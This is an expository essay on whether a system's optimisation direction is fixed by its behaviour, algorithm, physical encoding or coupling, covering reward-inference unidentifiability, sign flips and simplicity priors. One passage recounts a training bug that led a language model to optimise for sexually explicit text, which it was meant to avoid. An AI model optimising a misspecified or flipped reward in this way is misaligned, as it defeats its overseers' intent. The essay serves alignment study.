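# Whether optimisation direction is a property of a computation or of its physical implementation

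## Optimisation direction and the levels that might fix it

Optimisation direction is the end of an ordering of outcomes that a system pushes towards. If each outcome has a number, the direction is whether the system maximises or minimises that number. Maximising a quantity is equivalent to minimising its negative, so a system can be described either way. Whether anything makes one description the right one is an open question. It matters to researchers in agent foundations, the theory of what an agent is and what it takes to have a goal, because they want to say what a system's goal is, and a goal with its sign reversed is a different goal. It also matters to philosophers of computation, who ask what makes it true that a physical object computes one function rather than another, because taking the larger of two numbers is a different function from taking the smaller.

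Even a very simple machine raises the problem. A wire runs to it from each of two levers. The left wire is at 3 volts and the right wire at 1 volt. The machine compares the voltages and pulls the lever whose wire has the higher voltage, so it pulls the left lever.

We can also give each lever a reward, a number for how good it is to pull. If the reward is the voltage, the left lever is worth 3 and the right lever 1, and the machine maximises reward. If the reward is minus the voltage, the left lever is worth −3 and the right lever −1. The machine is unchanged and still pulls the left lever, which now has the lower reward, so on this reading it minimises reward.

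An electrician can change the result by rewiring the device to pull the lever with the lower voltage, so that the right lever moves.

The two changes are easy to confuse because both turn a "maximise" into a "minimise". The change of reading is a joint sign flip, which negates the reward and reverses the rule for choosing, so behaviour stays the same. The rewiring is a single sign flip, which reverses only the rule, so behaviour changes. Negating the reward while keeping the rule at "maximise" is also a single sign flip. It leads to the same lever as the rewiring, because the right lever has the higher negated voltage.

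| Wiring picks | Reward is | Reward of left, right | Description | Lever that moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| higher voltage | voltage | 3, 1 | maximises reward | left |
| higher voltage | minus voltage | −3, −1 | minimises reward | left |
| lower voltage | voltage | 3, 1 | minimises reward | right |
| lower voltage | minus voltage | −3, −1 | maximises reward | right |

A single flip does not always change behaviour. If both wires carry 2 volts, the highest voltage is also the lowest. If the machine has a third lever and the rule is to pull the one in the middle, reversing the order does not change which lever that is.

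Arguments about direction go wrong when they apply a fact about one kind of flip to the other. A joint flip connects two descriptions of one system, whereas a single flip turns a system that seeks food into one that avoids it. So the fact that "maximise" and "minimise" are interchangeable under a joint flip doesn't show that there is no real difference between a system that seeks food and one that avoids it. Nor does the difference between those systems show that every optimiser is in itself a maximiser or a minimiser, because that would require a fact that separates the two descriptions connected by a joint flip.

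### Planners, rewards and policies

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use a notation that expresses each flip in one line. They ask whether an observer could infer what a person wants from what that person does, given that people make systematic mistakes.

A reward function, R, assigns each state and action a number meant to express how good it is for the agent. A policy, π, is the full map from situations to actions. The machine's policy specifies which lever moves for every possible pair of voltages, and one pull of the left lever is a single entry in it. A planner, p, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It encodes all the agent's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function that together yield a policy are a decomposition of that policy, written p(R) = π.

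In the machine's most obvious decomposition, R is the voltage on the lever and p is "take the action with the highest reward". Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R): negate the reward first, then plan as usual. The negative of "take the highest" is "take the lowest", which is an anti-rational planner, one that picks the worst actions by the reward function it receives. The joint flip is then a matter of cancelling minus signs:

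−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A single flip gives either −p(R) or p(−R). These are the same policy under the definition, so both kinds of single flip moved the right lever.

So a decomposition contains more information than the behaviour it yields. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) writes this as an inequality, H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of an observer's uncertainty. If an observer knows the machine's whole policy and has narrowed its decomposition to two equally likely candidates, "maximises voltage" and "minimises minus voltage", she has zero bits of uncertainty about the policy and one bit about the decomposition, which is the sign.

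The same paper holds that anyone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward. For the machine, this is true of the reward's sign but not its size. An observer who knows the policy, and knows that the planner takes the highest reward, can deduce that the left lever has the higher reward, but she cannot tell whether the rewards are 3 and 1 or 30 and 10.

### The joint flip in engineering

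Engineers routinely perform joint flips. *Optimizing a single objective*, a section of a textbook on planning, calls the negated problem an "upside-down" version of the original and finds no fundamental change in the result. Control engineers usually minimise a cost, while researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, maximise a reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) converts one into the other with the equation J(π) = −V(π), where J is the expected total discounted cost of following policy π and V is the expected total discounted reward.

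Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and a robot has two routes. The first costs 3 and then 1, for a total of 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. The second costs 1 and then 3, for a total of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. If reward is the negative of cost, the total rewards are −3.5 and −2.5. A robot that minimises cost and a robot that maximises reward both take the second route.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimising can be safely swapped for maximising with negated step costs whenever the total is a linear function of those costs. That covers plain sums, discounted sums, long-run averages and the expected values of all of these. The swap can fail when the total is not linear. Suppose the total is the sum of the squared costs, and the choice is between one step that costs 1 and one step that costs 3. Minimising selects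 the step that costs 1, since 1 is less than 9. Negating the step costs leaves the squares at 1 and 9, so only the rule has flipped, and maximising selects the step that costs 3. Negating the total instead of the step costs fixes this.

### Candidate levels

If some fact supplies the missing bit, it could lie at any of several levels of description.

The most accessible level is input-output behaviour, which is the policy. An observer who can set both voltages but can't see inside the machine will soon find that the lever with the higher voltage always moves. This rules out the rewired machine, but it doesn't distinguish "maximises voltage" from "minimises minus voltage". Behaviour also leaves more than the sign undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy given a suitable planner, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still cites their result as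 a basic limit on inferring rewards from behaviour.

Perhaps the observer should look at the internal algorithm, the steps by which the machine gets from voltages to levers. Imagine a second machine that inverts the two voltages, to −3 and −1, and then selects the lower. The two machines have identical policies, so nobody could tell them apart from outside, but a circuit diagram would show the second machine's inverter and "select the lower" stage. Someone who locates direction in the algorithm can therefore say that the original maximises and the second machine minimises.

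It is less clear that a diagram settles which internal quantity is the reward. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a post from the same line of work as Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, describes an agent whose complete algorithm is to press one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then press a second button until the observer presses the switch again, and so on until it shuts off after a large number of turns. The post gives three natural candidates for the agent's reward.

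The level below the algorithm is the physical encoding, the rule for which physical states stand for which symbols or numbers. The original reading of the machine took 3 volts to stand for the number 3. The copper also permits a reading on which 3 volts stands for −3, and the unmodified machine then selects the lower number. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *it is perfectly valid for programmers to use their own assumptions*, makes the same point about computers. Computers commonly store the sign of a number as one bit, with 0 for positive and 1 for negative. If a programmer negates a program's rewards, has its planner look for the minimum, and runs it on hardware with the opposite sign convention, the same wires are active in the same pattern as when the original program ran on ordinary hardware. The commenter asks in what sense the difference between rational and anti-rational could be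 in the program at all, rather than only in somebody's model of it. The answer depends on what it takes for a physical system to run a given computation. Philosophers call this relation implementation and have rival theories of it.

A fourth candidate is the system's coupling to its surroundings, meaning what its inputs track and what its outputs move. If we cross the two leads that run from the machine to the levers, without changing anything inside it, the comparator still selects the left input, but the right lever now moves. If we also cross the input leads, the machine again pulls the lever with the higher voltage. Since crossing one pair of leads changes the outcome while every internal part stays the same, we cannot tell which outcome the machine produces by inspecting only its inside.

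Coupling might also help determine whether the voltage is a reward or a cost. It seems natural to call the voltage on each wire a reward if it rises with the charge that the lever delivers to the machine's battery, and a cost if it rises with the damage that the lever does to the machine. Georgiev and colleagues recommend something similar for engineering, where they want designers to use what they call truecost, a cost that maps directly onto physical quantities such as time and energy (or onto money, in a business), instead of numbers that somebody tunes until the robot behaves as intended. But this advice is for designers who already know that they want to save energy, and it does not show that energy use is a cost for the robot itself.

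### Two questions about direction

The word "direction" covers two questions, and the candidate levels do not do equally well on both.

One question is which outcomes the system brings about. The machine moves the lever with the higher voltage. A single flip changes this, but joint flips do not, so there is no puzzle about maximising and minimising here, and behaviour and coupling together settle the question.

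The other question is whether a quantity inside the system is a reward or a cost. A joint flip changes only the answer to this question, so the question is empty as far as prediction goes. If a third lever at 5 volts were added, someone who thinks the machine maximises voltage would expect it to pull the new lever, and so would someone who thinks it minimises minus voltage.

They differ on how well the machine is doing. The usual measure is regret, the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the actual policy earned. With the original two levers, if the reward is voltage, the machine earns 3 out of a possible 3, so its regret is zero. If the reward is minus voltage, the same pull earns −3 where −1 was available, so its regret is 2, the largest these levers allow.

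### What a wrong sign costs

The difference matters when somebody tries to help. Suppose the machine stands in for an agent whose reward is voltage. After watching it for a long time, a helper settles on the flipped decomposition, in which the agent wants low voltage and is very bad at getting it. This theory predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly, so every later observation fits it. The helper then pulls the right-hand lever for the agent, which gets 1 instead of 3. With a hundred levers, the helper would have picked the worst one. Other mistakes about the numbers do much less harm. A helper who thinks every reward is twice its true size, or ten points higher, still pulls the left-hand lever.

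Caution can reduce a helper's worst-case regret only so far. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result from work on corrupted reward signals, which says that whatever policy a helper adopts in complete ignorance of the reward function, some reward function will give it at least half of the worst regret possible. For example, a helper might have to choose between two levers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −1, without knowing which is which. The worst possible regret is 2, from taking −1 when 1 was available. A helper who always pulls the left lever has a regret of 2 if the left lever is the bad one. A helper who tosses a coin expects a reward of 0 whichever lever is good, for an expected regret of 1. This is half of the worst case, and no policy can guarantee less.

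*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an accidental sign flip. The researchers were training a language model to continue passages from books in ways that people would rate as positive and happy. The training objective combined a reward, which a second model had learned from those ratings, with a "KL penalty", which grows as the text drifts from what the original language model would have written. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers say this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. One flip probably reversed the whole objective, including the penalty, and the other reversed the penalty again, which left only the reward reversed.

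The instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only text of that kind, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out only after the run finished. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

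## What input-output behaviour fixes

Armstrong and Mindermann start with an observer who knows a system's whole policy, including its response to situations that have never come up, and knows how its surroundings react to each action. Their setting is a Markov decision process without a reward function: a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The observer has to supply the rewards herself, and knows only that each one lies between −1 and 1.

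Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can already predict every action. No real observer has this much information, but assuming it separates misjudging the policy from being unable to infer the reward from a known policy. Someone with ten observations may get the reward wrong because she has misjudged the policy. If an observer who can predict every action still can't tell what the reward is, more observations won't help her.

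### Every reward function fits

Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The one-line proof, which they call trivial, takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R. They call this the indifferent planner.

The lever machine from the previous section pulls whichever lever has the higher voltage. Suppose somebody claims that its reward is 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right, whatever the voltages. The indifferent planner returns "pull the lever with the higher voltage" for every reward function, including this one. So everything the machine does is consistent with the theory that it wants to pull the left lever and is bad at it.

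The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce the policy does so under some reward function. Behaviour therefore rules out the planners that could never produce the policy, but no reward functions.

Probabilities don't rescue the observer. To update her beliefs about R, she needs to know how likely the policy would be if R were the reward, and that depends on the planner:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over planners p.

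Say she considers only two rewards, voltage and minus voltage, and only two planners, "take the highest" and "take the lowest". If the reward is voltage, the machine's policy arises only from "take the highest". If the reward is minus voltage, it arises only from "take the lowest". An observer who thinks the two planners equally likely gets a likelihood of 0.5 in both cases and learns nothing about the reward. If she is 90% sure that agents take the highest, the odds move nine to one in favour of voltage, but all of that movement comes from her opinion about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that no set of facts about what is the case implies a conclusion about what ought to be, unless somebody adds a premise. (They argue that a preference for simple explanations is not enough of a premise.)

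### The flipped planner

One objection to Theorem 1 is that the indifferent planner barely counts as a planner, because a planner should respond to the reward it receives. We could exclude the indifferent planner by making this a requirement.

That requirement rules out the indifferent planner but not the joint sign flip. The negative planner −p responds to rewards as much as p does, because any change in the reward that would make p switch levers would, with its sign reversed, make −p switch levers. The pair (−p, −R) yields the same policy as (p, R) because the minus signs cancel.

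To preserve behaviour in a decision with several steps, the switch from maximising to minimising negated rewards has to apply at every step. Suppose the left lever opens a room with two more levers, worth 5 and 0, while the right lever pays 3 and ends the game. A maximising agent goes left because it expects to take the 5. If the rewards are negated, they become −5, 0 and −3. A planner that minimises at every step values the left lever at −5 and the right lever at −3, so it also goes left. But a planner that minimises now and expects to maximise later values the left lever at 0, so it goes right. An observer could therefore distinguish an agent that reverses only its current choice from the original.

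### Regret from the sign alone

In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, Reg(π, R)(s) is the regret of policy π in state s when the reward function is R. The bound from the previous section, for a helper who knows nothing about the reward, is then

max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ × max over R and π′ of Reg(π′, R)(s).

The sign ambiguity is enough to produce a worst-case regret of at least half the gap between the best and worst policies. Take the reward function with the widest gap, and suppose the best policy earns 10 in total, the worst earns −6, and the helper's policy earns 4. Her regret is 10 − 4 = 6. If the true reward is the negative of this one, the policy that was worst is now best and earns 6, while the helper earns −4, so her regret is 10. The two regrets add up to 16, the whole gap, and would do so whatever her policy earned, because anything she gains under one sign she loses under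 the other. So at least one of the regrets must be 8 or more.

A helper who trusts an inferred reward and maximises it, instead of hedging, loses all 16 if the sign is wrong. Being good at planning makes this worse, because a clumsy helper with the wrong sign would sometimes fail to reach the worst outcome.

The bound assumes complete ignorance of the sign. If the helper had good grounds to be 99% sure of it, her expected regret from maximising would be 0.01 × 16 = 0.16, and she should probably go ahead. But those grounds can't come from the agent's behaviour.

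### Why more environments do not help

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, had long known that the same behaviour can be consistent with more than one reward. They could resolve much of this ambiguity by observing the agent in other environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how much of the ambiguity this method can remove, assuming that the agent behaves optimally and that its reward depends only on which state it reaches.

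Some of the ambiguity is a matter of units, and no experiment can or needs to remove it. If α is a positive number and c is a constant, the reward functions R and αR + c have the same optimal policies in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh liken the difference to that between dollars and cents.

The scaling factor α must be positive because a negative one would reverse the agent's preferences. For example, negating the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives −1, −2, −3 and −4, which rescale to 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the agent's favourite state is now the first instead of the last. In the proof, a policy is optimal when certain weighted sums of the rewards are all at least zero. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number preserves these inequalities, but multiplying by −1 reverses them. Amin and Singh's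 observer can therefore tell R from −R, unless the agent is indifferent between all its options, but only because they have told her that the agent maximises.

The rest of the ambiguity arises because behaviour in one environment may reveal too little about the reward. An agent's choice between two rooms doesn't show how much it likes a third. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition rules can recover the reward, up to units, from a small number of environments. The one exception is a constant reward, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

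Reward shaping is a less obvious ambiguity. It changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns any number you like to each state. Suppose a robot can get from the hall to its dock through the kitchen or through the garden, and the discount factor is 0.5. The kitchen route pays 1 and then 4, for a total of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The garden route pays 2 and then 1, for a total of 2.5. Now let Φ be 4 for the garden and 0 everywhere else. Entering the garden pays 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, and leaving it pays 1 − 4 = −3, for a total of 4 + 0.5 × (−3) = 2.5. The total hasn't changed, so neither does the robot's choice.

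In this example, shaping changed one reward from 1 to −3 without changing the robot's preferences, so the sign of a single reward does not reliably indicate the direction of optimisation. A joint flip changes the whole ordering of policies by reward, but shaping does not.

A second environment can expose shaping. Suppose the observer also gets to watch a robot with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.4:

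| Explanation | Totals at 0.5 (kitchen, garden) | Route | Totals at 0.4 (kitchen, garden) | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximises the original rewards | 3, 2.5 | kitchen | 2.6, 2.4 | kitchen |
| maximises the shaped rewards | 3, 2.5 | kitchen | 2.6, 2.8 | garden |
| minimises the negated original rewards | −3, −2.5 | kitchen | −2.6, −2.4 | kitchen |

If the second robot goes through the kitchen, the observer can reject the shaped rewards, but observing more environments would never let her reject the flipped explanation. If the planner takes the environment M as a second input, then −p(−R, M) = p(R, M) for every M, so the two explanations make the same prediction in every environment. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann treat irrationality as a separate and worse source of ambiguity.

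Observing someone in more environments does help to identify a mistake that he makes in only one of them. Suppose a man wants colder milk and turns the dial of his fridge to 1, not realising that higher numbers mean colder. An observer who saw only this would conclude that he likes warm milk. If she also saw him put ice in his drinks and carry his shopping in a cool bag, she would conclude that he likes cold things and has misread the dial. But she reaches that conclusion by assuming that he is usually competent. If she allowed that he might be wrong about everything, she could treat the ice and the cool bag as mistakes too, and still conclude that he likes warm things.

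### Noisy agents

Real agents don't do the same thing every time, and we might hope that their mistakes would give the direction away. The standard model of a noisy agent is Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ):

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), summed over actions a′.

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best one.

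Take two actions with Q-values of 1 and 0, and let β be 2. The probability of the first action is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. Flipping signs gives the following:

| β | Q-values | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.88 |
| −2 | −1, 0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 1, 0 | 0.12 |

The noise doesn't help the observer, because she needs to know which action is the mistake. The agent is wrong 12% of the time on the first row and 88% of the time on the second. The action frequencies are the same on both rows, however long she watches.

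The frequencies fix the product of β and the difference between the Q-values. This product equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 2. The observer can split 2 into 2 × 1, 4 × 0.5, or −2 × −1. If she knows β, she can calculate the difference. If she knows only that β is positive, she can tell which action is better but not by how much.

### What the assumption of rationality buys

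Once the observer assumes that the agent tends towards higher reward, behaviour turns out to be quite informative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximises its expected reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, so that it gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Its policy has the same exponential form as a Boltzmann-rational one, with 1/λ in the place of β, although the Q-values also count future bonuses. They take λ to be known and not negative. In their Theorem 1, the reward functions that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

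f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over next states s′,

where T gives the transition probabilities and v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. It is possible to see by counting why this much freedom remains. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities per state, since they have to add up to 1, so n numbers are left over, one for each state.

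For a single choice with no future, v is a constant added to both rewards. With λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 2, and the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12 from above, λ log π is −0.06 for the first action and −1.06 for the second, so the first is worth 1 more, as it should be. With λ = −0.5, the values are 0.06 and 1.06, so the first action is worth 1 less. Given the size of λ, the data determine the size of the difference, but its sign depends on the sign the observer gave λ.

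As with Amin and Singh, a second environment removes most of the remaining freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward function but have sufficiently different surroundings or discount factors, their policies together fix the reward up to an additive constant. Amin and Singh could not recover the reward's scale, because a perfect maximiser's choices show only which action is best. When the maximiser is noisy and λ is known, how often it chooses other actions also shows how much better the best one is.

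Some irrationality can make rewards easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a rational agent that moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, so its choice reveals nothing about them. An optimistic agent accepts the risk and heads for the larger reward, which is up in one case and down in the other. But an observer can infer the rewards from this behaviour only if she knows the agent is an optimist.

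Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the observer needs to assume for several models of behaviour. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known positive β, the policy fixes the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Neither change affects the ordering of policies, so the observer learns the agent's complete ranking of policies in that environment, and therefore its direction.

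She can rank the actions correctly without knowing the right β. If the true value is 2 and she assumes 4, she infers a difference of 0.5 between Q-values that really differ by 1, but the ranking is still correct. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong but positive β always preserves the ordering of policies, and that no other error about how the agent behaves is guaranteed to. If she only wants to know which policies are optimal, she can be wrong about more, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This is a weak assumption about rationality, but an anti-rational agent violates it because its most frequent action is its worst.

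They also offer a way to measure how bad an error about the reward is. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together, yet an agent that maximises one does the opposite of an agent that maximises the other. Their standard measure corrects for shaping, redistribution and scale. It runs from 0, for reward functions that rank policies in the same order, to 1. A reward function and its negative are 1 apart, unless all policies do equally well under that reward function.

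This measure shows a serious limit on what the observer has learned. Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 3, and the right lever leads to one of two equally likely outcomes, each worth 1. Redistribution can change those outcomes to 1001 and −999 while keeping the average at 1, so the agent's behaviour fits both versions. Now suppose the first outcome's probability rises to 51% in a new environment. On the altered rewards, the right lever is worth 0.51 × 1001 − 0.49 × 999 = 21, so a helper who relied on them would pull it, although the agent still prefers the left one. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old policy can be arbitrarily close to exact opposites in the new environment. The same is true of almost any change in the discount factor. An observer who assumes rationality therefore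 learns the direction only for the environment in which she watched, unless she has evidence from other environments or restricts what the reward can depend on.

The assumption that β is positive can be read as a hypothesis or as part of the definition of "reward". As a hypothesis, it concerns an agent whose reward is determined by something like its internal workings or what it would say it wants. The hypothesis could then be false, and behaviour alone would never show this. If the assumption is part of the definition, whatever a system reliably brings about counts as its reward. This settles that the lever machine maximises voltage, but only because we have agreed to describe systems as maximisers. The identifiability theorems are compatible with both readings because they apply only once the sign of β has been chosen.

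### Learning the planner from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tests whether a machine can learn the planner along with the reward. Its motivating example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes only that people are noisily rational can't rule out the second explanation, which reverses both the bias and the preference.

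The experiment used simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the twelve kinds of agent, one was optimal, five were biased, and six were noisy versions of these. Two of the biased agents discounted the future inconsistently, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. A neural network served as the planner, taking in a map and a reward function and returning a policy. The researchers could adjust the network to fit the policies, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards.

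The researchers first assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar maps. They point out that this is not enough, because the network could still learn that an optimal agent minimises the negative of its true reward. So they tried two further assumptions. In one version, the network learned the planner from 7,000 policies shown with the correct rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. This settles the sign, because anyone who knows the reward in one task can see whether the agent goes towards it and can carry that over to the next task. In the other version, the researchers gave no rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal. They trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent before letting it adjust the planner and the rewards together.

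To score each method, they planned optimally with the inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward this earned, as a share of the maximum. The averages over the twelve agents were as follows:

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| start from an optimal planner, then learn planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| assume a noisily rational planner | 79.7% |
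| assume an optimal planner | 67.0% |
| learn planner and rewards together from an arbitrary start | 2.6% |

The last row gives the result without an assumption about rationality, which was a score of 2.6% for each of the twelve agents. A score this near zero suggests that the inferred rewards were uninformative rather than reversed, since planning with a reversed reward should lead to the penalty squares and a clearly negative score. Getting the same score for every agent also suggests that the inferred rewards had nothing to do with the agent. The experiment therefore shows that, without a starting assumption, nothing guided the network towards a useful reward.

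Shah and colleagues also checked how well each method predicted the agent's actions on new maps with the same rewards but with the walls moved. For the optimal agent, the method that started from an optimal planner predicted 63.6% of actions correctly, and the method with the arbitrary start predicted 72.4%. (These figures are low because several actions are often equally good.) But the rewards inferred from the arbitrary start were worthless, so choosing between the methods by their predictions would have meant choosing the wrong one.

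The researchers were lukewarm about the overall approach because the network planned imprecisely. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimality, the score for the optimal agent rose to 98.1%, against 86% to 89% for the versions that learned the planner. They concluded that the loss in precision outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support learning slightly more than this conclusion suggests, because the exact planner scored only 8.7% on the noisy version of the optimal agent and averaged 71.9% over all twelve agents, below both successful learning methods.

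These results come from 2019 experiments on small grids, with simulated agents instead of people. A better network would plan more precisely and should narrow the gap to 98%. It would still need to start from known rewards or an assumption that the agents are near-optimal, because a perfect network can represent "minimise −R" as exactly as "maximise R".

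## Whether the simplest explanation picks out the right sign

In the main result of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't learn the sign by applying Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If the razor did work here, the observer could learn the sign without assuming that the agent is rational. Most people would apply it to the lever machine, because "minimises minus voltage" looks like a needlessly complicated description. It contains two minus signs that cancel, and they would cross both out.

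### Simplicity as program length

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A list of a million nines has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A list of a million dice rolls almost certainly has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the list will print it. The complexity of x, measured in bits, depends on the programming language L, so we write it K_L(x). A simplicity prior halves an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit of complexity, so an explanation with 3 extra bits starts out one-eighth as likely.

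A simplicity prior normally makes induction possible despite "no free lunch" results, which show that no method of learning beats any other on average over all the ways the world could be. Suppose a lamp has flashed red and green in turn for 20 flashes. The next six flashes could go in 64 ways, and if we treat all of them as equally likely, we can't use the pattern so far to predict what comes next. But the program "alternate" is shorter than any program that alternates for 20 flashes and then does something else, so a simplicity prior favours more alternation. Theorem 1, by which every reward function fits every policy, is also a no-free-lunch result, so we might expect the same remedy to work.

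### Three cheap explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three decompositions that they call degenerate. All of them start from the policy π.

The simplest idea is to combine the indifferent planner p_π, which returns π for every reward function, with a reward of zero for everything, giving the pair (p_π, 0). On this account, the agent wants nothing but still acts as it does.

Another option is the greedy planner, p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. To make it follow the policy π, let the reward R_π(s, a) be 1 if π takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. When the lever machine's wires carry 3 volts and 1 volt, its policy is to pull the left lever, so pulling the left lever has a reward of 1 and pulling the right lever has a reward of 0. An agent described by (p_g, R_π) wants to do exactly what it does in every situation, and never makes a mistake.

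A joint sign flip then gives (−p_g, −R_π). This agent hates everything it does and does it every time.

| Pair | Reward of left, right | Rule | Regret per pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0, 0 | follow π | 0 |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1, 0 | take the highest | 0 |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1, 0 | take the lowest | 1 |

None of these would be much use to a helper. If she believed a person's reward was zero everywhere, she would have no reason to do anything. If she believed it was R_π, she would make him keep all his habits, including his mistakes, and if she believed it was −R_π, she would stop him from doing whatever he was about to do.

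### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove

The degenerate pairs are simple because each is the policy plus a short wrapper. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because any program that outputs such a pair can output the policy with one more step, applying the planner to the reward.

The wrapper's length depends on the language it is written in. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair takes a billion characters. Occam's razor would then select the right pair, but only because the designer had written the answer into the language. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a description of one language in the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

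Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state the condition that their proofs need. It concerns four operations on a pair (p, R):

- F₁ works out the policy p(R) and returns (p_π, 0).
- F₂ works out the policy and returns (p_g, R_π).
- F₃ does the same as F₂ and then negates both halves, which gives (−p_g, −R_π).
- F₄ negates both halves of the original pair, which gives (−p, −R).

A language is c-reasonable if none of these operations ever adds more than c bits:

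K_L(Fᵢ(p, R)) − K_L(p, R) ≤ c, for every pair (p, R) and every i from 1 to 4.

Ordinary programming languages should satisfy this for a fairly small c, because a programmer can write each operation in a few lines. For example, "take the highest" needs only a loop, a comparison and a variable to store the best value so far.

In a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of complexity of the simplest pair compatible with the policy (Proposition 7). To prove this, let (p, R) be that simplest pair. Applying F₁ gives (p_π, 0), whose complexity is at most K_L(p, R) + c. Its complexity is also at least K_L(p, R), because (p_π, 0) is itself compatible with the policy. The same argument with F₂ and F₃ covers the other two pairs.

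Proposition 8 is about the sign. It states that if (p, R) is any compatible pair, the complexity of (−p, −R) is within c bits of the complexity of (p, R). F₄ turns (p, R) into (−p, −R), so the negated pair is at most c bits longer. Applying F₄ again restores the original, so the original is at most c bits longer than the negated pair. Hence

|K_L(−p, −R) − K_L(p, R)| ≤ c.

Say c is 40 bits and the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000 bits. Then the degenerate pairs take between 1,000 and 1,040 bits. If some other compatible pair takes 5,000 bits, its negative takes between 4,960 and 5,040 bits.

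### Charging for running time

Program length doesn't measure how long a program takes to run, and the greedy pair is short but slow. To find the action with the highest reward, the greedy planner has to evaluate R_π for every available action, and each evaluation runs the whole policy. With 100 levers, it runs the policy 100 times to choose which one to pull.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that take this into account. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the lengths of the programs for p and R, and KT adds the running time itself. If the policy takes a million steps, running it 100 times instead of once adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to Kt and 99 million to KT.

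Neither measure excludes the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner runs the policy once and ignores the reward, so it is about as fast as the policy. The argument for the greedy pair assumes that a planner can read the source code of its reward function. A modified greedy planner checks whether the code has the form "run this policy and return 1 if the action matches". If it does, as in the greedy pair, the planner runs the policy once and copies its answer, which takes little more time than the policy needs. If it doesn't, the planner searches through the actions as usual. Either way, it takes the same actions as the greedy planner. The same modification works for the negated pair.

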